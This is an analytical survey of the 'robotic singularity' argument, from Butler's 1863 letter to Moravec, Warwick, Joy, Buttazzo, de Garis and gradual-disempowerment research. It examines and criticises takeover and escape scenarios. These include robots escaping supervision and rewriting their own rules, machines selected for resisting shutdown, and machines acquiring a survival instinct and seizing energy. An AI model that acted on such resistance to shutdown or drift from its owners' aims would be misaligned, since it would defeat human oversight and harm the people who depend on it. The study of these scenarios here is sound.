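# The Robotic Singularity: Would Self-Reproducing Robots Come into Conflict with Humans?

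## What the robotic singularity argument says and where it came from

The robotic singularity is the supposed point at which robots improve and reproduce themselves without human help and their growth escapes human control. Writers who take the possibility seriously often also predict that the robots would amount to a new branch of life and would sooner or later fight humans for resources or control. The idea draws on computer science, evolutionary biology and a good deal of fiction. Samuel Butler, an English author then farming sheep in New Zealand, set out most of it in a newspaper letter in 1863, long before the computer.

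No single text gives the whole argument in an agreed form. Pieced together from its various tellings, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines come to improve their own design, so that each generation helps to design the next.
2. Machines come to reproduce without people. They make working copies of themselves and find the materials and energy to do it.
3. Their line of descent acquires interests of its own, distinct from those of the people who started it.
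4. Those interests clash with human interests over resources or control.

Therefore humans and machines come into open confrontation.

In this argument, a machine has an interest if its behaviour reliably works towards some outcome, such as keeping its energy supply, whether a designer put the tendency there or natural selection favoured it. The machine does not need feelings, and it does not need to hate humans to come into conflict with them. The Singularity Institute, a Californian research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed the spontaneous "robot rebellion" as science fiction. It argued that the danger comes from scarcity, because humans need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for them.

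Self-improvement and independent reproduction can each occur without the other. A program might redesign itself repeatedly on computers that people still build, house and power, and a factory on an asteroid might copy itself from a fixed plan without ever getting better. Even a factory that both redesigns and copies itself may keep pursuing the goals its owners set, and so never develop separate interests. Separate interests need not clash if the two parties want different things or gain more from trade than from seizure. The step from a clash of interests to open confrontation is usually left unstated in the argument, and it can fail too, because rivals often settle and sometimes one of them is too weak to fight.

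Using the argument as a forecast means multiplying the probabilities of its premises. If each of the four premises has a probability of 0.8, conditional on the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 0.41. It falls to about 0.33 if the final step to confrontation also has a probability of 0.8. These figures apply only to this route to conflict. A single badly designed machine that never reproduced could still do great harm, so rejecting independent reproduction does not show that advanced machines are safe.

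Popular versions tend to merge the steps of the argument. Will Wright, the designer of the Sims games, told Scientific American that machine self-awareness would lead to self-improvement, over generations that might pass in a few hours, and to self-replication and better machines with no humans involved. Wright starts from self-awareness, which the four premises don't require. He also moves from redesign to replication with almost no explanation, although a machine that can design a better version of itself would still need a mine, a smelter and a chip factory to build it.

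### Two loose labels

The use of "singularity" for technological change goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who made the word popular, recounts this in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, republished by The Decoder. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and reserved the word for the creation of intellects greater than human. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) instead used it for a moment around 2045 when AI would remove any distinction between humans and machines.

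None of these senses involves a robot building a robot. "Robotic singularity" has no settled source, and one of the few texts to apply the term to reproducing robots is a comment a few lines long. In that comment, *The Singularity*, Payne (2014) responded on the website Robohub to a Popular Science column about the myths of robotics. He proposed that self-replicating factories, "robots building factories to build more robots", were a much stronger candidate for a robotic singularity than AI, and that only unavoidable limits on resources would hold them back. He expected the companies and investors that got in early to become the tycoons of the coming age. In other words, he expected the robots to remain property, and he did not predict a war.

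The other label, "machine phylum", comes from biology. A phylum is a major branch of the tree of life, such as the molluscs or the arthropods, whose members share a common ancestor. Calling machines a phylum means regarding them as a separate line of descent on that scale. At present this is a metaphor. An animal carries the plan for its offspring in its own cells, but the information needed to build a toaster is in drawings, factories and the heads of engineers, and one toaster descends from another only through those people. If machines could reproduce independently, the metaphor would become much more literal.

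The phrase is easily confused with an older one, "machinic phylum", which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari coined in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980). Christian Hubert's *machinic phylum*, a short entry that collects the relevant passages, shows that their meanings differ greatly. At one point Deleuze and Guattari equate the machinic phylum with a "technological lineage". Their example is metalworking, in which smiths follow the variations in a material and work on them with certain operations to produce traits such as hardness and sharpness, and eventually a sabre or sword. But a few pages later they describe the phylum as matter itself in movement, both natural and artificial.

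The philosopher Manuel DeLanda (also spelled De Landa) introduced the term to English-language readers interested in technology in his book *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991). He used it in the wider sense, defining it as "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe". In *Out of Control* (Pauline, De Landa and Dery, 1993), a three-way conversation for Wired magazine, he gave the example of a hurricane. He described a motor as anything that draws heat into a reservoir and circulates it through differences of temperature. A hurricane does this without anyone building it, so in his view humans did not really invent the motor. *The Machinic Phylum* (DeLanda, 1997) gives an earlier example, in which metal particles on the lifeless early Earth sped up chemical reactions and so helped the first proto-living things to form by chance.

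A hurricane therefore belongs to DeLanda's machinic phylum, although it does not reproduce and is not in conflict with anyone. DeLanda also uses "singularity" in his own sense, to mean a transition point at which order emerges spontaneously out of chaos, and the phylum is the set of all such points. A writer who relies on his vocabulary to cite him for the claim that machines are becoming a new branch of life has misread him. He did supply a memorable picture of that claim, but it came from Butler.

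### From Butler to the robot uprising

The idea of machines making machines appeared in print before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The narrator of *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, marvels at it in a passage about industrial Manchester. Within a decade or so of Darwin's book, several British writers had combined the idea with his theory of evolution, as Taylor and Dorin recount in their history of the subject, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018).

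The argument began with Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler proposed that machines were a new kingdom, after the mineral, vegetable and animal kingdoms, and that they had developed very quickly from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern. He saw signs of descent in them. Some had rudimentary organs that no longer served a purpose, and small watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might yet drive clocks to extinction. He argued that usefulness to people had shaped the development of machines as natural selection had shaped that of animals. Because people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every day, he thought we were "ourselves creating our own successors" and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are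 to us.

Butler did not expect this to be unpleasant, because the machines would need humans and so would treat them well. People fed them, repaired them and above all delivered their young. Without mankind, the machines would be at least as badly off as humans would be without animals. This dependence would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, in a manner "we are hardly yet able to conceive". He thought that day very remote, but pointed out that people had every incentive to bring it nearer and that machines already helped to make machines.

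In Butler's account, the earliest full statement of the idea, machines become supreme without being able to reproduce independently. Independent reproduction removes the guarantee of peace because it would let them survive human extinction.

Butler's letter ends by calling for "war to the death" against machines, urging people to destroy every one of them at once. He adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, as the whole letter is half a joke. But the machines in it attack nobody, and humans start the war because they foresee losing control and want to strike while they still can.

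Butler later changed his mind more than once. In a second letter to the same newspaper in 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body, which left no second species for humans to fight. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he returned to the idea of rivalry in a subtler form. He no longer required each machine to produce a copy of itself. He argued that a complicated machine was more like a city or a society, and that machines reproduced collectively, as when one kind of machine makes the parts of another. They could have a reproductive system even though they needed human help, just as flowers have one even though they need bees. On this view, people already serve as part of the machines' reproductive system, and they do it for money. Butler feared that machines would prey on this preference for material gain and evolve to their makers' detriment, and that human bodies would degenerate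 as they had less and less to do.

This is a real objection to the way the four premises are set out. If collective reproduction with human helpers counts as reproduction, a machine phylum has existed since the Industrial Revolution, and the abrupt break that the word "singularity" implies may never come. The reply is that people, unlike the bees that pollinate clover, can decide to stop helping, by closing a factory or refusing to fund the next model. As long as they can, the machines' reproduction depends on human choices. Butler's answer was that economic competition leaves people much less free to refuse than they suppose.

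Alfred Marshall, a contemporary of Butler's and later a founder of modern economics, described how machines might acquire interests without any human choosing them. Around 1867 he gave a talk to a Cambridge discussion club about a machine whose brain was a set of wheels joined by bands. The bands tightened whenever two wheels turned together, so the machine learned by association. Marshall then supposed that the machine could make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those that suited their surroundings best would find fuel most easily and last longest, and natural selection "would thus be in full operation". The talk had little influence because it stayed out of the scientific literature until 1994, but it contains the whole mechanism behind the claim of separate interests: copying, accidental variation, inheritance, and differences in survival.

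The popular image of the robot uprising has another origin and a rather different logic. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for drudgery. Its robots are grown in vats, not made of metal, and are closer to clones, as the Open University notes. They cannot reproduce. Robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but a few humans hold the senior posts and keep the formula for the living material in a safe. One of the scientists experiments with giving robots feelings such as pain and irritability. The robots come to despise their masters and revolt. The last humans, surrounded in the factory, find that the formula is their only bargaining chip, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors.

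Čapek's robots reach open war without meeting either of the first two premises. They neither improve their own design nor reproduce independently, and they are hostile because of a decision made in the laboratory. At the end, they fight over the means of reproduction. The play is fiction and isn't evidence of what robots would do, but it is a useful contrast to Butler. He reasoned that machines would treat humans kindly because they needed them, whereas in the play that need gives the robots a reason to seize the means of reproduction.

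American magazine fiction of the following decades supplied the rest of the argument. The machines in S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) service themselves, reproduce, and design their own offspring, and Wright presents their takeover as the next stage of evolution. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines with the same abilities live peacefully beside humans until invaders from another solar system kill the humans. Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) comes closest to the complete argument. Western commanders in a long war build killer robots that repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for designers to stay near, so people leave them to reproduce alone, and they begin to design new, more human-like kinds of killer. Even in this story, the robots' hostility comes from humans, who built the first ones as weapons.

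### Good's explosion and DeLanda's historian

Scientists took up the first premise separately. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The British statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism by which this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a sufficiently good machine would design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962) then imagined how engineers might build such a machine. They would start with one that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend a good deal more money on one with that of a baby, and slightly more on a baby Newton.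 They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

The most quoted version is a very short argument in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which writers usually date to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

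Good defines the machine as better than people at everything intellectual, so it is hard to dispute that it would be better at designing machines. But his "unquestionably" is stronger than the definition justifies. He assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and his few sentences do not establish that. He was also overconfident about dates. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a collection of his sayings, includes his judgement that such a machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

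Good's writing supports only the self-improvement item on the list. His machine has no body, builds no factory, and designs its successors rather than having descendants in Butler's sense. He also didn't think conflict was the natural outcome. In 1959 he wrote that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". The later paper opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Gizmodo observes that discussions of the singularity rarely leave out the passage about the intelligence explosion. The opening sentence gets far less attention, perhaps because it presents the machine as necessary for human survival rather than as a threat to it.

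In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, DeLanda contributed the point of view of a future robot historian tracing the origins of its own kind. Erik Davis, in a 1992 review that Burning Shore republished in 2024 under the book's title, picks out the central image, in which humans would appear to such a historian as "industrious insects" that pollinated a species of machine-flowers without reproductive organs. This is Butler's comparison with the bees, retold from the machines' side. It also keeps Butler's point about dependence, since the flowers cannot reproduce without the insects.

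The book is a history of military technology. Gareth Branwyn, reviewing it for Street Tech under the title *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, says it mainly traces the gradual transfer of judgement from soldiers to machines and the armed forces' efforts to take humans "out of the loop" by letting weapons and command systems act without a person's approval. In these efforts, a human institution is pursuing a human purpose. Readers who treat the robot historian as a prophecy leave out DeLanda's conclusion, which is a plea for partnership. He argues that research into robotic intelligence could equally produce computers that work with people, and he hoped that the evolutionary paths of humans and machines might become a symbiosis.

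### Three kinds of replicator

Butler, Marshall and Payne all wrote about machines that reproduce, but they had different kinds of machines in mind. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a book-length history, divides these machines by what they can do.

A *standard-replicator* only builds faithful copies of itself. People have discussed this kind since the late 1600s, when readers of Descartes, who had described animals as machines, began to wonder whether a machine could have young. An *evo-replicator*, or evolvable replicator, makes copies that vary and pass on the variation, so natural selection can act on them. Marshall's machine is an evo-replicator. A *maker-replicator* produces other goods on command as well as copies of itself. It is economically attractive because the owners pay to build and deliver only one machine, which becomes two, then four, then eight, and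 the whole population can then turn sea water into fresh water, collect solar energy or mine an asteroid. Payne's factories are maker-replicators. The categories can overlap. Von Neumann's theoretical design of the 1940s, for example, could both manufacture other goods and evolve.

People have an obvious motive to build maker-replicators, but the evolutionary case for robots having separate interests applies to evolvable replicators. If a maker-replicator copies itself faithfully, the thousandth factory has the same purposes as the first, and the main danger is that the factories spread unchecked. Taylor and Dorin report that engineers working on maker-replicators mostly regard evolution as a hazard, because their machines might develop unexpected abilities, and want safeguards to prevent it. Researchers who want evolution have other aims, such as growing an AI more capable than any that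 humans could design, or studying how intelligent life arose. For the robotic singularity argument to hold, a manufacturing system would have to evolve, either because its safeguards fail or because someone leaves them out.

Deliberate redesign is another way to bring them together, which the division does not single out. The machines in *Automata* and *Second Variety* redesign their offspring on purpose rather than waiting for accidental mutations. A manufacturing system controlled by a sufficiently capable AI could do the same, and Good's explosion would then take place in hardware. Such variation could be much faster than Marshall's, and it need not favour survival, since the designing machine might choose changes that serve its owners' aims or, equally, some aim they never intended.

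How close we are to self-reproducing robots depends on what counts as a machine that makes machines. Taylor and Dorin point out that other machines have probably made every component of a phone or a toaster, and that people are becoming less necessary at each stage from mining to delivery. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, adopt the same three categories but class the factory where robots construct other robots as science fiction. The two descriptions are compatible if the test is whether machines can make other machines without people. Machines are involved in nearly every step of making other machines, as Butler noticed in 1863, but people still run the process as a whole.

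## The case that self-reproducing robots will clash with humans

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most complete case for a clash, though the clash he described involves very little fighting. In *Mind Children* (1988), he pointed out that people depend on a growing body of knowledge stored outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Intelligent robots could take over this cultural inheritance and carry it forward by themselves, "including their own construction and increasingly rapid self-improvement". Human genes would then have lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor.

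Moravec therefore believed from the start that machines would both improve and reproduce without human help. Over the next decade he worked out why this would be bad for humans even if the machines were not hostile to them.

### Losing to a better competitor

The best-known version of the argument is in Moravec's book *Robot* (1999). He wrote that species rarely survive a meeting with superior competitors, and gave South America as an example. Marsupials flourished there until a land bridge rose at Panama and placental mammals arrived from the north with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems. In his telling, the newcomers eliminated nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. He expected superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, pushing up the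 prices of all three until people could no longer afford to live.

Competition for land could leave most people unable to afford food, even if every sale is voluntary. A farmer can pay no more for a hectare than its crops will earn. If a robot company can earn ten times as much by covering the land with solar panels and computers, it will outbid the farmer. Similar companies will keep buying farmland until food costs more than most people have. Meanwhile, robots will have taken the jobs that used to pay wages.

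Moravec thought competition would gradually remove the protection people might get from owning robot companies and living on the dividends. According to a review of *Robot* in The Globe and Mail, he reasoned that a company that pays its owners uses resources that a rival could put into growth, so it becomes uncompetitive. He expected capitalism to end in this way within a century. In the short run, he wanted governments to tax robot companies heavily and pay most people a generous pension from birth.

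In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly". This alarmed him less than it alarmed others, because he regarded them as humanity's children and thought people should bow out once they had nothing left to contribute. Readers who reject that view can still accept his forecast.

### How the machines get loose

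Moravec believed that people could keep control on Earth for a long time. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a society around 2050 in which robot companies do the work and people, who alone can vote, give themselves an income by taxing the companies. The robots' designers build in an elaborate version of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws against harming humans, perhaps including all of company law, so that a robot company has no desire to cheat. Other clauses require law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue company, by refusing it services or by using force.

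But the same controls give companies a reason to leave Earth. Voters tax large and dangerous plants there heavily, yet a company needs enormous research projects to keep up with its competitors. So it moves the research into space, where a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow to almost any size using local materials and energy. In a 1995 Wired interview, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions, the journalist Charles Platt explained that such a colony could build everything it needed, including copies of itself. People would still control it through the parent company. Moravec then asked what would happen if the parent went out of business and left its research division in space unsupervised, and answered "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

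The division's software would still contain the old laws, but Moravec expected them to matter less and less, because a machine far from humans and free of taxes would rarely face a situation where they applied, and because it could rewrite itself without voters' approval. Competition with other machines would then strongly influence which of its aims lasted.

This is a better argument for separate interests than the one he offered two years earlier. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that as robots became more competent they would make more autonomous decisions "and so will slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". But making more decisions does not by itself give a machine new purposes. A chess program makes millions of decisions without acquiring any purpose that its programmers did not give it. The later version describes a specific failure, in which the owner disappears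 and the machine can change its own rules.

Moravec's essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* gives a reason why the size of space might not prevent a clash. As the robots' territory grows, a smaller and smaller fraction of it is undeveloped, so success depends more and more on making better use of the matter and space they already have. Machines in space would also develop faster than those on Earth, and according to another part of the excerpts at Elon University, they would eventually be tempted to use the planet itself. In *The Age of Robots*, an entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be "eaten", meaning that another takes over its space, materials and energy for its own goals. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to people who stayed too long on slow-moving Earth.

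Moravec still did not predict a war. He expected superintelligent machines to settle most of their conflicts by compromise, joint venture or merger. He told Platt that warfare among robots would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Humans would, in his view, suffer from the competition mainly as bystanders, although he suggested that the clauses against rogue companies might have to be expanded into a planetary defence.

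Moravec expected former companies to keep much of their law and former humans to stay decent, since a good reputation is valuable to a being that lives for ever. But he also expected them to absorb the humans who lagged behind, which is in some tension with this. Perhaps they could keep a good reputation while being decent only to those with something to trade, but he did not say so.

He was confident that robots would design their successors, largely because of a calculation about computing power. He compared the circuits of the human retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, estimated that the retina performs a billion calculations a second, and scaled this up to about ten trillion for the whole brain. Computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he thought hardware would match the brain within fifty. He expected robots to pass through reptile, mammal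 and primate stages and reach human competence in the 2030s, when their owners could give them instructions such as "make more robots" or "make a smarter robot".

Moravec returned to the calculation in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, where he discussed the computers of 2008. He now estimated the brain's computing power at 100 trillion instructions a second and expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also reported that only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide and that the companies behind them were struggling or defunct. The reptile stage, which he had once expected in 2000–2010, was clearly behind schedule.

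### Pressure to let go

Moravec's machines escape through a bankruptcy, but Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, thought people would give up control deliberately, one sensible step at a time. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that businesses have a strong economic incentive to automate and that armies face an even harder choice, because a side whose weapons wait for a person's approval may lose to one whose weapons do not. He thought arms races would therefore keep making weapons more autonomous, and that governments would struggle to curb the pressure.

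*Moths to the Flame*, a book about computers and society, uses the same reasoning. A bank or refinery that installs a better computer system forces its competitors to buy one or go under. Disabled people would welcome a legged wheelchair, but an army would also want a small legged robot that could carry a listening device or a bomb up a drainpipe. This part of the case does not depend on recklessness, because buyers who dislike where things are heading may still have good reason not to be the only ones who stop.

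Warwick also explained how machines might come to resist people without anyone intending it. Suppose that many machines can modify themselves and that their owners sometimes switch some of them off. A machine whose changes happen to make it harder to switch off will, on average, run longer. Over time, a growing share of the machines still running will behave as if they had a will to survive. This can happen even if the machines never reproduce, although reproduction would speed it up by spreading the successful changes. However, some machines must succeed in resisting their owners, who have a strong reason to remove any machine that disobeys them.

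Warwick argues that humans might be unable to stop machines more intelligent than themselves, partly because machines could expand almost without limit and spread into space, where people could not follow. His argument is mainly about machines improving themselves, having separate interests and struggling with humans for control, and it relies less on machines reproducing independently.

Warwick was sometimes too quick to see intentions in machines. John Durant, who reviewed his book for the New Statesman, picked out a passage about Deep Blue, the chess computer that won the first game of its 1996 match against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. Warwick wrote that the computer had let Kasparov win after showing him who was the better player. Deep Blue searched chess positions and could not have wanted to let him win. The survival argument doesn't depend on machines having such intentions,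 and is stronger without that assumption.

### An accident that copies itself

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about reproduction itself in his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000. Dixon (2000), in the newspaper article *Manifest Technology*, summarises Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans an endangered species.

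Joy saw self-replication as the danger these three fields share, because one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but the new technologies might require little more than knowledge, so a small group or even one person could start an unstoppable process.

If a replicator doubles its numbers every *T* days and people need *R* days to notice and stop it, they will face about 2^(*R*/*T*) replicators for each one that escaped. If the response takes 30 days, a replicator that doubles daily will have become about a billion, while one that doubles monthly will have become two. Joy's argument is therefore far stronger for engineered germs or microscopic machines than for factories, unless the factories go unnoticed for a very long time.

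An accident of this kind does not require robots that improve themselves or have interests of their own. Joy expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and thought such robots would follow. He wrote that it would then be only a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He also took Moravec's forecast of human extinction seriously, but drew the opposite conclusion about what to do, and called on scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

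### Competition for energy

Of these writers, Giorgio Buttazzo of the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa comes closest to accepting the whole argument, including its violent end. In *Rise of artificial general intelligence*, Buttazzo (2023) uses "singularity" for the point at which machines match humans in every activity. He extrapolates from past progress that this will happen around 2030, or between 2040 and 2050 if technical problems and regulation delay it. After that, he expects machines to keep improving at the same exponential rate or faster, and cites Good's intelligence explosion in support.

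He thinks it natural to assume that a superintelligence that became self-aware would develop a kind of survival instinct, trying to avoid deactivation and gather all the energy it needed to keep evolving. In nature, he argues, creatures live together peacefully when energy is plentiful but compete and become aggressive when it is scarce. Machines that evolved much faster than human society, with purposes people could not understand, might therefore come into conflict with humans over energy. He finds it hard to imagine humans having even a slim chance of winning.

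Exponential growth supports his argument for as long as it lasts. Suppose machines use a thousandth of the world's energy, their demand doubles every three years, and the supply stays the same. Ten doublings multiply demand by about a thousand, so the machines would need the entire supply after 30 years. If they started with only a millionth, it would take 30 years longer. An abundant supply can postpone competition, but demand that keeps doubling will use it up unless the supply keeps pace.

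Buttazzo misstates world energy consumption in 2021 as about 175 billion kilowatt-hours. He probably meant 175 trillion, since 175 billion would give each of nearly eight billion people only about 22 kilowatt-hours for the whole year, roughly what a refrigerator uses in a month. The mistake doesn't affect his argument.

Buttazzo also fears that machines will stop depending on people, a dependence Butler had found reassuring. People and machines now rely on each other, but autonomous machines may no longer need anyone to gather their energy or to repair, build and improve them. By then, people will have put machines in charge of transport, power, food and defence, so switching them off could be disastrous. He thinks that shutting down every computer on the planet would already be catastrophic today. He sees merging with the machines as the one way out for humans.

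### A war over whether to build them

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who spent years trying to evolve brain-like electronic circuits, expected a great war before machines were capable of fighting it. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a godlike machine with trillions of times a person's mental capacity. He predicted that the question of whether to build artilects would dominate this century's politics and split humanity into two camps.

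He called those who want to build artilects Cosmists. They believe that creating a higher form of intelligence is humanity's destiny, close to a religious duty, and that stopping at the human level would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Their opponents, whom he called Terrans, argue that nobody can guarantee an artilect would treat people any better than people treat the insects they step on, so the only way to remove the risk is never to build one. A third group, people who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, would seem just as dangerous to Terrans.

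De Garis argues that this disagreement will become a war because the Terrans face a deadline. Once artilects exist, the Terrans will be too weak to do anything about them, so any attack must come before then. The Cosmists can work this out too, and will arm themselves. De Garis predicted billions of deaths because both sides would have late twenty-first-century weapons and because the death tolls of major wars had risen since Napoleon's time. A trend drawn from a handful of wars is a poor basis for such a number, but the reasoning about the first strike does not depend on it.

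Butler had also urged people to strike first, but de Garis adds a group of humans who will defend the machines. The war he describes requires only that many people on both sides believe artilects are coming and that each side regards the other's victory as unbearable, even if no robot ever improves itself, reproduces or wants anything.

Moravec and Buttazzo both noticed smaller versions of this problem. Moravec warned of "very ugly confrontations" if people secretly turned themselves into powerful robots despite a legal ban. As a compromise, he proposed letting them do so if they gave up their legal standing as humans and left Earth. Buttazzo opposes bans on AI research because he thinks they would drive it underground, where the results would be less predictable. He also mentions terrorist attacks on the technology, which he thinks would only delay it.

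### One chain, with some weak links

These writers fill some of one another's gaps, and their arguments join into a single chain:

1. Companies and armies hand more decisions to machines, because those who hold back lose to those who don't.
2. The machines become able to design better machines.
3. Some of them acquire the means to mine, build and power their successors without people.
4. Beyond human supervision, they drift towards whatever keeps them running and growing.
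5. Their demand for energy, matter and space reaches the share that people need to live.
6. People lose that share in the market or by force, unless they have already gone to war with each other over the machines.

The claim about the pressure to automate is the best argued of these. Warwick and *Moths to the Flame* identify who benefits from each step and the consequences of refusing. The claim about design has some support, but much of it is extrapolation. Moravec's estimates concern the speed of computers, and speed alone does not enable a computer to design a better one.

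Moravec, Joy and Buttazzo mostly assert that robots could produce more robots without human help. Moravec takes one sentence to describe a colony growing from a small seed to a facility of almost any size. Joy calls the move from an intelligent robot to a robot species a "small step", and Buttazzo says only that machines "may no longer have to depend on us". None of them explains what the seed would have to carry, or how it would make its first computer chip.

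Moravec gives a cause for the drift in his abandoned research division's aims, so his argument is stronger than Buttazzo's, which assumes that a self-aware superintelligence would have a survival instinct. The growth in demand then depends on machines continuing to want more. Competition might lead them to do so, as might instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival.

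Buttazzo and Moravec both start from a shortage of energy and materials but reach different conclusions. Buttazzo reasons that machines would become aggressive, as hungry animals do, while Moravec thought superintelligent machines would usually find fighting too wasteful. Neither works out what terms humans and machines might offer each other before fighting broke out.

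## Why others expect coexistence, quiet displacement or no singularity

### Sharing a planet

Some writers accept that machines will overtake people in important ways but see no reason for conflict. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, the Harvard astrophysicist Chaisson (2014) bases this view on the history of the universe. He measures how complex something is by the energy that flows through each unit of its mass. By this measure, some machines are already more complex than people. His figures, in watts per kilogram, are at most about 0.01 for stars and galaxies, 0.1 to 10 for plants and animals, about 50 for modern civilisation (counting only the mass of its people) and about 1,000 for a commercial airliner.

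Chaisson agrees that change is speeding up, but he finds no sign of a unique event in his data. The origin of life, the first many-celled creatures and the birth of language would each have looked like a singularity at the time. Some of these transitions led to coexistence, as when plants and animals adapted in ways that benefited both. He therefore suggests that "men and machines need not compete, battle, or become mutually exclusive". They might form a symbiosis, or live side by side as each becomes more like the other. He also notes that growth of this kind often levels off, as it already seems to have done for engines and aircraft.

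In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account of a singularity. Eden reads Chaisson as rejecting only discontinuity. Chaisson rejects the last of the four premises of the robotic singularity argument, that machine and human interests must clash.

Chaisson's precedents are weaker than they look, because most plant and animal species died out during the hundreds of millions of years that the two groups have coexisted, and humans are a single species. Chaisson himself writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers, and that new forms of complexity may eventually supplant humanity. His measure is also a poor guide to who would win a contest, since an airliner scores far higher than a human brain but can't refuel itself. He shows that coexistence is possible, but gives no particular reason why machines would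 choose it.

James Lovelock, the English scientist who proposed that living things together keep the Earth habitable, gave a reason to expect coexistence in his book *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings that design and build themselves and think about 10,000 times faster than people. They would see us roughly as we see plants. But the slowly brightening Sun threatens to overheat the Earth, and living things help to cool it by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. Lovelock thought that a surface temperature close to 50°C would make an ocean planet unliveable even for electronic life. The machines would therefore share humans' interest in preserving the living world. He accepted that machines will improve themselves, reproduce and become a separate kind of being, and disagreed only with the claim that they would come into conflict with humans.

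A calculation in Chaisson's paper supports part of this, because it implies that machines on Earth would have a reason to limit their own growth. Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat. Humanity used about 19 terawatts when he wrote, and he estimates that using about 4,800 terawatts, or 4% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, would warm the surface by 3°C. That is eight doublings away, or about 280 years if energy use grows by 2% a year. A machine economy that started from 19 terawatts and doubled its demand every three years would reach that level in 24 years.

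Lovelock's machines would have much less reason to keep people than to keep forests and plankton, which help to cool the planet, because people mostly heat it. A shared interest in a cool planet may not even restrain the machines' energy use, because each one would get the whole benefit of the energy it used while the heat spread to all of them. Countries have the same problem with carbon dioxide. Moravec's robots, which leave for the asteroids, would not need a habitable planet at all. So Lovelock's argument works best for machines that stay on Earth and can coordinate with one another, and even they would have more reason to protect the biosphere than to protect us.

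### Losing influence without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without a battle or any AI plotting against them. They reject the robotic singularity argument's conclusion that humans and robots would come into open confrontation. Their account also doesn't depend on most of that argument's premises, since the machines need not reproduce independently or have interests of their own.

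Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the researchers think people influence them more, though less visibly, because none of the systems can run without human work and thought. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies look after human wants largely because humans do the work and spend what they earn.

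The process begins when AI becomes a cheaper substitute for that work. An employer can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train, and the employer must pay a minimum wage and social security contributions and follow safety rules. Competition then pushes firms to hand over decisions to AI, as Warwick had argued. People also stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon have, which speeds up the process. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues plot, wages rise at first and then collapse before the last tasks have been automated, so the early years could be quite reassuring.

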